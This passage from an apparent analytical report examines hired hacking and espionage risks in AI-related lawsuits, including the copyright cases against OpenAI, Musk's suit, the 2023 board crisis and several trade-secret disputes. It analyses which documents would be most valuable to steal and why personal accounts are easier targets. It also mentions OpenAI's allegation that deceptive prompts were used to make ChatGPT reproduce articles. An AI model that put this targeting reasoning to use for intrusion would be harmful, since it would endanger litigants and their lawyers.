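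Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much this changes. Alan Chapell, a privacy expert, said in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that Turley's words probably destroy the fair use defence, while other experts thought the documents damaging but not decisive. Microsoft says that Hecht wrote in a personal capacity and that it employed him to offer divergent views. Copying is not infringement just because an employee calls it theft. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and its economist found no effect on visits to the publishers' websites. The Authors Guild's *Unsealed Briefs in Authors’ Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) alleges, citing messages in that case, that senior executives knew their copying of books was illegal, but the Guild is a party to the dispute.

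All these messages came out through the courts, which shows how much a lawsuit can reveal without any theft. A thief might have gained by getting them earlier, because the publishers sued in December 2023 and the public did not read Turley's words until nearly three years later.

### OpenAI's claim that the Times hacked ChatGPT

In a February 2024 motion in the Times case, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It was referring to the prompts, or typed instructions, used to make ChatGPT reproduce Times articles for examples in the newspaper's complaint. According to BTW Media, OpenAI alleged that producing the examples took tens of thousands of attempts, excerpts from the articles themselves, a bug in the model and deceptive prompts. OpenAI did not allege that anyone had broken into an account or a device, so the accusation does not describe a hired intrusion.

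Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed some of the Times's claims but let the main copyright claims proceed. OpenAI still maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times manipulated its prompts in a way that ordinary users do not. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Wang for the prompts and for permission to question the consultant who worked on the examples, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Like an investigator, the consultant was an outsider paid to gather evidence for a litigant, but used a product that anyone can use.

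### The chatbot subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders entered into an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

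Private messages could matter even more to the subscribers' antitrust claims than to the copyright cases. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, but it generally lets companies make the same decision independently. The subscribers must therefore show an agreement, and public speeches are weak evidence of one. Messages between the laboratories could prove an agreement or show that the companies decided separately.

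Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs who allege an anticompetitive agreement must state facts that make it plausible, or a court can dismiss the case before discovery. A single message about a shared timetable could be enough to avoid dismissal. A message between two companies is also stored in at least two mailboxes, so an intruder can target whichever is less protected.

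### Stolen files in earlier cases

In the Nigerian oil arbitration, stolen documents reached a tribunal in a lawyer's name. The heirs of Vittorio Fabbri, an Italian businessman, said that Nigerian officials had helped others take over his company, Pan Ocean. In 2013 they took the dispute to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes in Washington. To win, they had to prove that the government and the company had worked together.

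The email seemed to provide that proof. Its attachments appeared to be requests by the government's lawyers that Pan Ocean pay their fees. The email bore the name of one of those lawyers, Oluwasina Ogungbade, so it looked like an admission rather than stolen material. Ogungbade denies sending it and would not tell Reuters whether the documents were genuine. Nigerian police wrote in a report that they strongly suspected unknown people had written the email. The hackers' list also included more than 100 Pan Ocean employees and other lawyers for the government.

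One of the arbitrators, the former Kenyan judge Edward Torgbor, warned in a minority opinion that documents of "dubious character" posed a "grave risk" to the tribunal's integrity. The family lost because the tribunal found that the government had played no part in the takeover. The family's Nigerian lawyer said that he and his colleagues were "all confounded" by their sudden luck. Patrizio Fabbri has denied any part in the hack.

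An anonymous sender could try the same thing in a copyright suit, but a federal judge would probably be harder to persuade than arbitrators, who usually apply looser rules of evidence. A leak could still help claimants indirectly, because once they knew that a particular message existed, they could request that message in discovery, and the defendant would have to produce it or give a reason for refusing.

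Daniel Feldman, the New York attorney who fought the Yukos companies, wants a federal court in Manhattan to throw out the 2019 verdict against him because of the hacking. He says the companies' investigators, Vantage Intelligence, paid for the hacking. According to Satter, Feldman says federal prosecutors privately confirmed the breach before Azari's sentencing in 2023 and gave him invoices that show Azari billing Vantage. The Justice Department declined to comment. Vantage referred questions to a lawyer who did not reply, and Reuters could not reach the Yukos companies.

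If the invoices are as Feldman describes them, they are much better evidence than most victims of hired hackers see, because they connect a named firm to the work. They would not show that Vantage's clients knew about it. The court also has to consider whether the hacking affected the result. Feldman argues that it must have, because he mostly communicated with his lawyers by email. But the jury found no evidence that he had caused any harm and ordered him to pay only $5, although he later lost his law licence for a year. No ruling on the motion had become public by early December 2026. Farhad Azima got an English judgment thrown out, which shows that such a challenge can work, though his opponent had also covered up the hacking.

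### Law firms as the way in

Hired hackers often target lawyers because a law firm keeps its clients' privileged messages in one place. The 1,000 or so lawyers on Reuters' list worked at 108 firms, including large international ones such as Baker McKenzie and Cleary Gottlieb. In 2018 alone, the hackers tried to break into more than 80 mailboxes at one Paris firm, Bredin Prat.

National authorities have since warned lawyers about hired hackers. In June 2023 Satter reported that the French cyber agency, ANSSI, had found that "mercenaries with offensive cyber capacities" were increasingly targeting the legal sector. The same week, Britain's NCSC reported seeing more hackers for hire in business dealings and legal disputes. ANSSI cited the Reuters investigation, so its warning is not fully independent of it, but researchers at Google and Meta have corroborated the findings.

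Lawyers in AI suits also hold developers' confidential files, because discovery gives those files to the firms suing the developer and to their expert witnesses. In the public versions of the September briefs in the Times case, traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' comments are redacted, but the opposing lawyers have seen the originals. Susman Godfrey, whose lawyer signed the publishers' brief, was also one of the two firms that represented the authors against Anthropic, so it has probably received material from two frontier developers.

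Courts and parties take precautions. OpenAI says it removed personal details from the 20 million conversations it produced and gave the Times access only under tight controls, which limit what the newspaper's lawyers can copy or print. Emails and memos are harder to restrict this way because lawyers need to quote them in briefs and show them to witnesses, and a developer's security team cannot protect copies on someone else's servers.

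### What discovery leaves for a thief

The claimants against OpenAI have obtained more through lawful discovery than most hackers could steal. Besides the 20 million conversations and the Slack messages, Judge Wang ordered the company in March 2026 to produce 88 million more chatbot outputs and parts of its president's private journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This weakens the comparison with earlier cases, because parties to an international arbitration like Pan Ocean's usually have much narrower rights to each other's documents, so they have more to gain from theft.

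That leaves mostly privileged messages and whatever an opponent has held back. In July 2026, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence that could be important to their case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI responded that it would continue to defend its users' privacy and fair use, according to the Free Speech Center. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. Litigants who think the other side is hiding documents have a stronger reason to pay for an intrusion, and may find it easier to excuse. But they can also ask a judge for penalties, which may be worth more than the missing documents.

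Publishers and their lawyers would also take a very large risk by hiring hackers. The English Court of Appeal's treatment of the claimants who hired Black Cube shows the consequences deception alone can have, and hacking is also a crime. A newspaper would damage the reputation its business depends on, and lawyers could lose the case, their fee and their licence to practise.

However, lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds also have a financial incentive in the opposite direction. The authors' lawyers could request up to 25 per cent of the Anthropic settlement, or $375 million. For a firm in that position, an extra $100 a book would raise the maximum fee by about $12 million. If the firm paid hackers $0.4 million and exposure meant losing the $375 million fee, a theft that produced this increase would break even at a 3 per cent chance of exposure. Prison and the end of a career are therefore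 stronger deterrents than the lost fee.

People with less to lose may be more likely to hire hackers. Reuters noted that large cases can involve third parties with an interest in the outcome, such as litigation financiers, who pay a claimant's legal costs in return for a share of the winnings. These third parties have no law licence to lose, and the court may not know who they are.

Defendants also have a motive to hire intruders. A developer that knew the lowest settlement its opponents would accept could save as much as a claimant could gain by learning the most the developer would pay. Many claimants are individual writers, who are unlikely to have a security team.

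## Founder and governance disputes

Founders and directors who fall out over control of an AI developer already know much of what its executives said in private, which a newspaper suing the company would have to learn through discovery. They may have kept confidential documents and can often guess which former colleagues hold others. They may also want things that a copyright claimant cannot ask for, such as removing the chief executive or reversing a restructuring.

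### The attempts on WeWork's executives

The closest known precedent involves WeWork, an American shared-office company. Reuters found that Indian hackers began targeting the email accounts of its co-founder Adam Neumann and other executives in August 2017, as WeWork was preparing to announce a $4.4 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank. Neumann heard about it from Reuters in 2020. By then he had lost his job at WeWork, his partnership with SoftBank had collapsed and he was suing SoftBank.

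Neumann hired a New York law firm to investigate. According to four people familiar with the matter, his lawyers asked SoftBank executives about the hacking in depositions, and the executives denied any knowledge of it. A few weeks later Neumann received a settlement of about $500 million from SoftBank, but nothing public links the settlement to the hacking. Reuters could not determine who had hired the hackers. Representatives of Neumann and SoftBank did not reply to its messages, and WeWork said it had blocked the attempts.

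The lawsuit is an unlikely motive, because in August 2017 Neumann and SoftBank were about to become partners. The investment is a more likely one, though the only evidence for it is the timing. Anyone competing with WeWork, negotiating with it or thinking of investing in it could have used the executives' emails. The hacking would also have cost little compared with the investment, 0.1 per cent of which would have paid for 220 mailboxes at BellTroX's top rate of $20,000 each.

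OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. If someone hacked a director or an executive during that crisis, the victim might still not know, given Neumann's three-year wait. The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tried.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders were convinced by 2017 that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018 after giving $38 million over several years. He later launched xAI, a for-profit competitor, and in 2024 sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission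 and profiting from it. He also sued Microsoft, accusing it of aiding them with $13 billion in investments. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, had attached no conditions to his money, and was trying to hurt a competitor.

Musk started with 26 claims. OpenAI (2026) told the court that four remained for trial against it by April 2026. The jury considered two of these, along with the claim against Microsoft. The two were breach of charitable trust (using donated money for something other than its agreed purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the charitable trust claim depended partly on whether Altman's and Brockman's messages to Musk around the time of the founding had created such a trust. Private correspondence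 from a decade earlier was therefore central to the case, and people on both sides had copies.

News reports give different figures for what Musk sought, and his court filings explain most of the difference. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) set out the ranges in his first notice of remedies, and Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) added them together and rounded. In April, Musk replaced that notice with *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), which asked for any money to go to OpenAI's charity. Schrager reported in the Daily Journal that C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, was still testifying to $134 billion when the verdict arrived.

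| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | Sum | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Musk's first notice | $65.5–109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3–25.1 billion from Microsoft, together $78.8–134.5 billion | Musk, according to OpenAI |
| 7 April | Musk's amended notice | No total | The OpenAI charity |
| 18 May | Wazzan's testimony | $134 billion | The OpenAI charity |
| 18–19 May | News reports of the verdict | Up to $150 billion | The OpenAI charity |

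Wazzan calculated the OpenAI figures by multiplying the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk. He put that portion at 50 to 75 per cent, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). If his low figure is based on 50 per cent and his high figure on 75 per cent, the nonprofit's share was worth about $131 billion to $146 billion. Each percentage point that Musk's lawyers could add to his portion would then have been worth more than $1.3 billion, so old messages about how much the other founders thought they owed him could have been very valuable.

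The April notice also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, make them give up their personal gains, hold OpenAI to its founding commitments and undo its conversion into a for-profit business. OpenAI called the change in requested remedies a "legal ambush" and part of a press campaign.

After April, Musk no longer stood to receive any money, so G, his expected gain from a stolen document, is hard to estimate. He could still have gained indirectly, because xAI competes with OpenAI, and the judge let the defendants question him about that. His stated aim was to stop private interests from taking over a charity. For the defendants, OpenAI and Microsoft, reducing Musk's chance of winning $134.5 billion by 0.1 percentage points would still have been worth $134.5 million, more than 300 times the $0.4 million fee in the earlier example. Nobody has accused either side of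 hacking to improve its chances in the case.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision. She agreed and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

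The filing deadlines were August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk had told the court that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, but the jury evidently thought he had known enough much earlier. The outcome depended on what Musk knew and when, so his messages mattered more than OpenAI's in this phase. In a founders' dispute, therefore, the company being sued can have as much reason to want the founder's email as the founder has to want the company's.

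Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He could not normally appeal yet, because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remain undecided, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary written after 10 August, reported that the judge had not yet ruled on that request and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The International Business Times describes a Ninth Circuit appeal in a different case, xAI's trade-secret suit over OpenAI's hiring of xAI staff.

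An appeal would probably be difficult to win. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and appeals courts are reluctant to revisit questions of fact. But the jury was advisory, and Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court.

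Musk and xAI allege in their antitrust claims that OpenAI and Microsoft limited competition by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. The judge has doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business, and Musk and xAI deny its allegations.

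On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate (MLex, 2026). The talks cover every claim that has not reached final judgment. According to Mondaq, each party must send someone with full authority to settle, and the mediator will tell the court only whether the talks took place and whether they succeeded. Each side has therefore probably decided what it would accept, and that figure would be very valuable to the other side, as in the earlier settlement example.

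Musk has also tried to buy control of OpenAI, through a failed xAI bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. A bidder can avoid overpaying by learning the lowest price the directors would accept, and the directors can hold out for more if they know how much the bidder can raise. A takeover offer may last only weeks, so discovery is too slow to provide either figure in time.

### The dossier on Altman

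On 6 April 2026, three weeks before the trial was due to begin, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated a dossier on Altman that reflected extensive surveillance. They discussed the article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", with a Lawfare editor in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

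Some later summaries describe Musk's role as more direct. In *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, a story for The Sacramento Bee, Russell wrote that, according to the article, Musk had hired investigators to compile the research, including by tracking Altman's flights and the parties he attended. Ordering that surveillance would be different from paying an intermediary who hands out the resulting dossier. The dossier also contained allegations about Altman's private life, which OpenAI calls "false and wholly unfounded".

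This is opposition research, and no published report on the dossier alleges hacking. Much of the reported surveillance can be done without access to anyone's accounts. Aircraft broadcast their positions, which hobbyists record and publish, and investigators can learn who attended a party by asking other guests or looking at photographs.

If the account is accurate, somebody has already been paying for private information about one side of this dispute, through intermediaries like those in the hacking cases. An investigator may also hire hackers without being asked to. That gives OpenAI a reason to protect Altman's accounts, but it is not evidence that anyone connected to Musk broke into them.

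OpenAI responded the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the company's restructuring, and asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon cited the New Yorker article, accused Musk of directing the circulation of the allegations, and listed Musk's earlier attempts to gain control, including a proposal to merge OpenAI with Tesla. The letter also mentions Meta. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, publicly accused Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg of working together against the company, according to Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’*, which cites CNBC.

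California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told The Sacramento Bee that it was reviewing the letter. Spokespeople for Musk and Meta did not immediately respond, and neither Musk nor Meta seems to have answered the letter publicly since. Neither state has announced any action on it. In June a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI itself on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), but the report does not connect that investigation to the letter.

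The letter came from a defendant shortly before trial, and press accounts of it include little evidence that Musk and Meta cooperated. Meta urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company (The Markup, 2025), but it had its own commercial reason to oppose the restructuring and could have done so without coordinating with Musk.

### Private records from the 2023 board crisis

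OpenAI dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, but the dismissal left many sensitive documents. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had written a 52-page memo for the board. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for the Musk case, he confirmed that the memo contained screenshots and that he had sent it only to the independent directors, with whom he was already in discussions. He also testified that he had thought about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

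Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the magazine described memos about Altman by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Both have since left to found rival companies, and OpenAI has no control over how well they protect any copies they kept.

People planning to remove a chief executive have good reasons to keep their records off company systems. The executive's staff may run those systems, and the logs can show when someone forwards or downloads a message. They are safer writing memos on a home computer, using personal email and photographing a colleague's screen with a private phone. Some also keep notes in case they later have to justify their decisions. Personal notes can matter for years, as Brockman's private journal has in the Times's copyright suit.

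Copies that directors keep on their own devices and accounts are usually easier to steal than the originals. A developer can require staff to sign in with a physical security key, look for logins from unusual places and erase a lost phone remotely. It generally cannot do any of this for a director's personal accounts and devices, and it may never learn of a break-in. Phones often copy photographs automatically to an online account, so an intruder with that account's password may get the pictures without touching the phone. Directors who resign lose access to company systems but may keep what is on their own devices.

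An intruder is also more likely to obtain a memo if more people keep copies. Suppose that *n* people each keep a copy in a separate account and that an intruder has a chance *p* of getting into any one account. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of obtaining at least one copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 5 per cent, the chance is 5 per cent for a memo kept in one account and about 34 per cent for a memo kept in eight. In practice, one person who notices a phishing message may warn the others, which would lower the chance.

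Lawyers in these disputes also hold copies of the documents. Cooley, the American firm that represented Sutskever at the deposition, is on the hackers' target list that Reuters obtained, though nothing connects those earlier hacking attempts to OpenAI.

### How much a theft would add

Courts and insiders have already released so much about OpenAI that a stolen document might add little. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence around the time Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial in January 2026, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), a repost of a column from The Verge. The evidence included parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, former technology chief Mira Murati, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and two former directors who had helped dismiss Altman. The jury later saw hundreds of pieces of evidence, according to The Philadelphia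 Inquirer (2026). Anyone could listen to the proceedings live from 4 May, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California announced in *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026).

Gonzalez Rogers also refused most requests to keep material about Musk sealed, letting him redact only one sentence. She allowed questions about his relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director whom she described as a "conduit" between Musk and OpenAI. Lawful demands also reach outsiders, including the nonprofit critics OpenAI subpoenaed.

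The verdict supports the view that theft would have added little, at least in court. Witnesses spent much of the trial on whether Musk and Altman were trustworthy, but the jury decided the case on dates, so another embarrassing memo about Altman would probably not have changed the outcome.

Press leaks also have limited value at trial because courts can exclude them as hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal on this ground and stopped Musk's lawyers from introducing it through a witness who had answered questions about it. A story based on stolen documents would probably meet the same objection, although a litigant who read it could still ask witnesses directly about the events. Such a story would have more effect on investors, employees and regulators, who are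 not bound by rules of evidence.

Some material is still not public, however. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal. Musk complained that OpenAI had selectively disclosed privileged material about the investigation, and the judge let witnesses say only that the company had consulted lawyers. A fuller record of what the investigators heard could interest a litigant, a rival or a journalist. The judge also kept the details of OpenAI's negotiations with the two attorneys general out of the trial. A company trying to block the restructuring could have used those details while the talks were still going on.

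Public records also arrive late. Much of the testimony about the board crisis was released about two years afterwards. In the meantime OpenAI was raising money, negotiating its restructuring and fighting off a takeover bid, so early knowledge of the directors' concerns would have been valuable to investors and competitors. Discovery in the Musk case had closed by January 2026, so it could not include what either side wrote later about the trial, the mediation or OpenAI's planned public offering.

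Musk and Altman would lose a great deal if someone traced a theft to them. The judge said before the trial that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify", and few discoveries would harm a witness more than evidence that he had hired hackers. Former employees and minor investors would risk less because their credibility is not at issue.

The released evidence can also help an intruder choose targets, which seems to have required inside knowledge in the Dark Basin case. For OpenAI's board crisis, published testimony and court papers identify the main memo's author, his lawyers and the group that received the memo.

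## Departing employees and trade secrets

Engineers and managers often leave AI developers for a direct competitor, and their former employers sometimes accuse them of taking files. The former employer's logs may show that somebody copied documents. They rarely show what happened next, because that evidence is in the employee's personal accounts or on the new employer's computers, where a hired intruder could look for it.

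### What a plaintiff must prove

Many American trade secret suits against departing employees rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer quotes its main definitions. The owner must prove that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation can mean acquiring the secret with reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly, or obtaining it improperly and then disclosing or using it without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage, so a company that hires hackers to search a rival's mail for its own secrets may itself commit misappropriation.

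Suing the new employer is harder in California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters. Some other states accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, that an employee who leaves for a similar job will unavoidably use the old employer's secrets. California rejects that theory because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The plaintiff has to show that the new employer itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret. As in an antitrust suit, the plaintiff must plausibly allege this before getting discovery, although most of the relevant facts are inside the rival company.

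Plaintiffs in other industries have supported trade secret claims with evidence visible from outside the rival company. The self-driving company WeRide accused former leaders of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. WeRide's expert said that AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it had shown publicly in the ten weeks since a former employee's last day. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial. Autodesk persuaded a judge to let its claim proceed by pointing to peculiar bugs that its software shared with a rival's.

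Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, argues that such signs are much harder to read in AI. Developers release more capable models so often that a sudden improvement proves little, and even the people who build a model cannot fully explain how it works. An outsider would struggle to show that a particular stolen file contributed to a particular ability. A stolen internal message saying that engineers had used the file would remove that difficulty, so the legal standard creates a motive for intrusion.

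### Lawful ways to find the evidence

A company can examine its own laptops, logs and accounts without asking a judge. In November 2026 Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, sued a former senior engineer who had joined a start-up called Rumor. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports Dorsia's allegation that the engineer planned the move using a Claude account that Dorsia paid for, and ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information. Employment contracts can let a company check more than its own systems. xAI's staff, for example, agree to return all company material when they leave and to let the company check that they have deleted their copies.

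Once it sues, a company can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within days. It can also ask for early discovery and for forensic images, complete copies of a device that experts can search for traces of deleted or transferred files. If the evidence suggests a crime, the company can go to the FBI, which can get warrants to search homes.

Each of these steps except searching the company's own systems eventually alerts the other side. Tishler warns that defendants have the most reason to destroy the internal records most likely to prove they used a secret. An intruder could copy those records before anyone knew a lawsuit was coming. The company could then tell whether the other side had withheld or deleted any of them during discovery.

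### ViSalus and Ocean Avenue

The best-documented American case of hired intrusion in a dispute between competitors began with staff departures. *Shamuses Plead Guilty to Hacking Conspiracies* (Courthouse News, 2015) reports that the diet-shake seller ViSalus filed three lawsuits in 2013 against Ocean Avenue and former employees, accusing them of breaking non-compete clauses by recruiting ViSalus's distributors. Such claims depend on who contacted whom and when, so the executives' private messages were an obvious source of evidence.

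Carlo Pacileo, the company's director of security, knew the investigator Nathan Moser from working in Afghanistan for the security contractor Blackwater. Reuters reported that Moser came to Pacileo's apartment in Hollywood with a bag of surveillance equipment, including listening devices to hide in ceilings. In its account, Moser suggested the hacking, saying he also knew someone who could break into email. This surprised Pacileo, who told Reuters, "I didn't know you could do that type of stuff."

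Moser brought in another investigator, Peter Siragusa. Prosecutors alleged that the pair hired Sumit Gupta, who later founded BellTroX, and Trent Williams, a Californian, to break into email accounts, Skype accounts and computers. According to *Private Investigators Indicted In E-Mail Hacking Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the group also installed a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing. They targeted three Ocean Avenue executives.

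Ocean Avenue's lawsuit, which ViSalus settled, alleged extortion and intimidation as well as hacking. One of the three executives, Kauri Thompson, also sued Moser, Pacileo and ViSalus in March 2015, accusing them of stealing trade secrets. ViSalus had itself gone to court earlier over disloyal sellers.

The criminal case continued after the settlement. A grand jury indicted Pacileo, the two investigators and the two alleged hackers in January 2015, and the FBI raided Moser's and Pacileo's homes the next month. Moser and Siragusa pleaded guilty in July and agreed to testify against the others. In his plea agreement, Moser said that Pacileo had paid for the hacking, either directly or through him. Pacileo pleaded guilty later. According to the plea agreements, members of the conspiracy were paid about $38,950 in total, less than four months of Moser's $10,000 monthly retainer.

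Siragusa also admitted ordering an intrusion into the computers of an employee of the software company Silvaco, to help a client who was suing for child support and employment benefits. The same people therefore worked on both a corporate rivalry and a family dispute.

The ViSalus lawsuits would be hard to repeat among AI developers in California, because employers there cannot enforce most non-compete clauses. An AI company in the state has to allege that a departing employee took secrets. That usually requires more evidence than showing that a former employee contacted a distributor, so the company may have a greater need for the rival's messages.

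### Rippling and Deel

In a well-documented recent case, Rippling is suing Deel, a rival seller of payroll and human resources software, over an alleged paid spy. Rippling's complaint, filed in March 2025, alleges that Deel paid Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Ireland, to pass on confidential information, and that he gathered details of customers, planned products and sales strategies. Blasting News' *Rippling contro Deel* (2026) reports that O'Brien had access to Rippling's Slack messages, shared documents and Salesforce customer records.

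Rippling set a trap by creating a decoy Slack channel called "d-defectors" and mentioning it in a legal letter to Deel's leaders. According to the court papers, O'Brien soon searched for the channel. The trap depended on ordinary staff not knowing about the channel, so that only someone tipped off by a recipient of the letter would look for it.

After receiving a legal order, O'Brien destroyed his phone and tried to leave Ireland, but he later cooperated with Rippling. In an affidavit for an Irish court, he described monthly payments, encrypted messages, and money sent through accounts connected to the family of Deel's managers. Rippling alleges that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, and his father, Philippe, ran a scheme that also targeted at least four other competitors.

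Deel denies the claims. It alleges that Rippling pressured O'Brien into telling a false story and that he was a whistleblower concerned about Rippling's business practices. Rippling denies this. O'Brien is an imperfect witness because he destroyed evidence and then sided with the company he had allegedly betrayed. The record of his search for the decoy channel is stronger evidence because it comes from Rippling's own systems and does not depend on his honesty, but it would not show who told him about the channel or whether anyone paid him.

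Judge Charles Breyer let the racketeering and trade-secret claims go ahead in February 2026. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg's coverage, reports that he refused to reconsider in September. Deel had asked him to bar O'Brien's testimony because O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 questions and requests, partly by citing the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Breyer found the request improper because Deel had refused assurances from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would stop relying on that right. He also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration, but Deel can still pursue some claims that Rippling's advertising misled customers.

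The lawsuit is civil, and no court has decided whether the spying took place as Rippling describes it. O'Brien's use of the Fifth Amendment suggests he saw some risk of prosecution, but it does not show that prosecutors have charged him or anyone at Deel.

If Rippling is right, its competitor used a Rippling employee in place of a hacker. An employee already has a working password, needs no phishing message and attracts little attention by opening company files. But an employer can monitor its own systems and set traps in them, which it cannot do with a lawyer's mailbox or an executive's personal account. A spy on the staff may therefore be easier to catch than a hacker who targets those accounts.

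### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Li was one of xAI's first engineers and helped to train Grok, its AI model. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage, after renaming and compressing them and deleting his system logs. He had just sold about $7 million of company shares. He resigned on 28 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports the accusation that he took xAI's "entire code base".

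xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days later, in a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. It sent Li a demand letter the same day. According to xAI, he admitted taking the files in two meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement, and then signed an agreement letting experts examine his devices and accounts. But xAI says that the passwords he supplied did not include the one for the most important account, which he had changed on the day of the letter. His lawyer replied that he did not remember it.

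xAI sued Li on 28 August and got a restraining order on 2 September. By then, Li's lawyers said, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized his phones and computers. The criminal investigation slowed the civil case, because Li invoked the Fifth Amendment when xAI asked where the data was. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he could invoke it only question by question, and let xAI seek evidence from third parties. The Free Press Journal reported in June 2026 that Li denies wrongdoing (*Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*).

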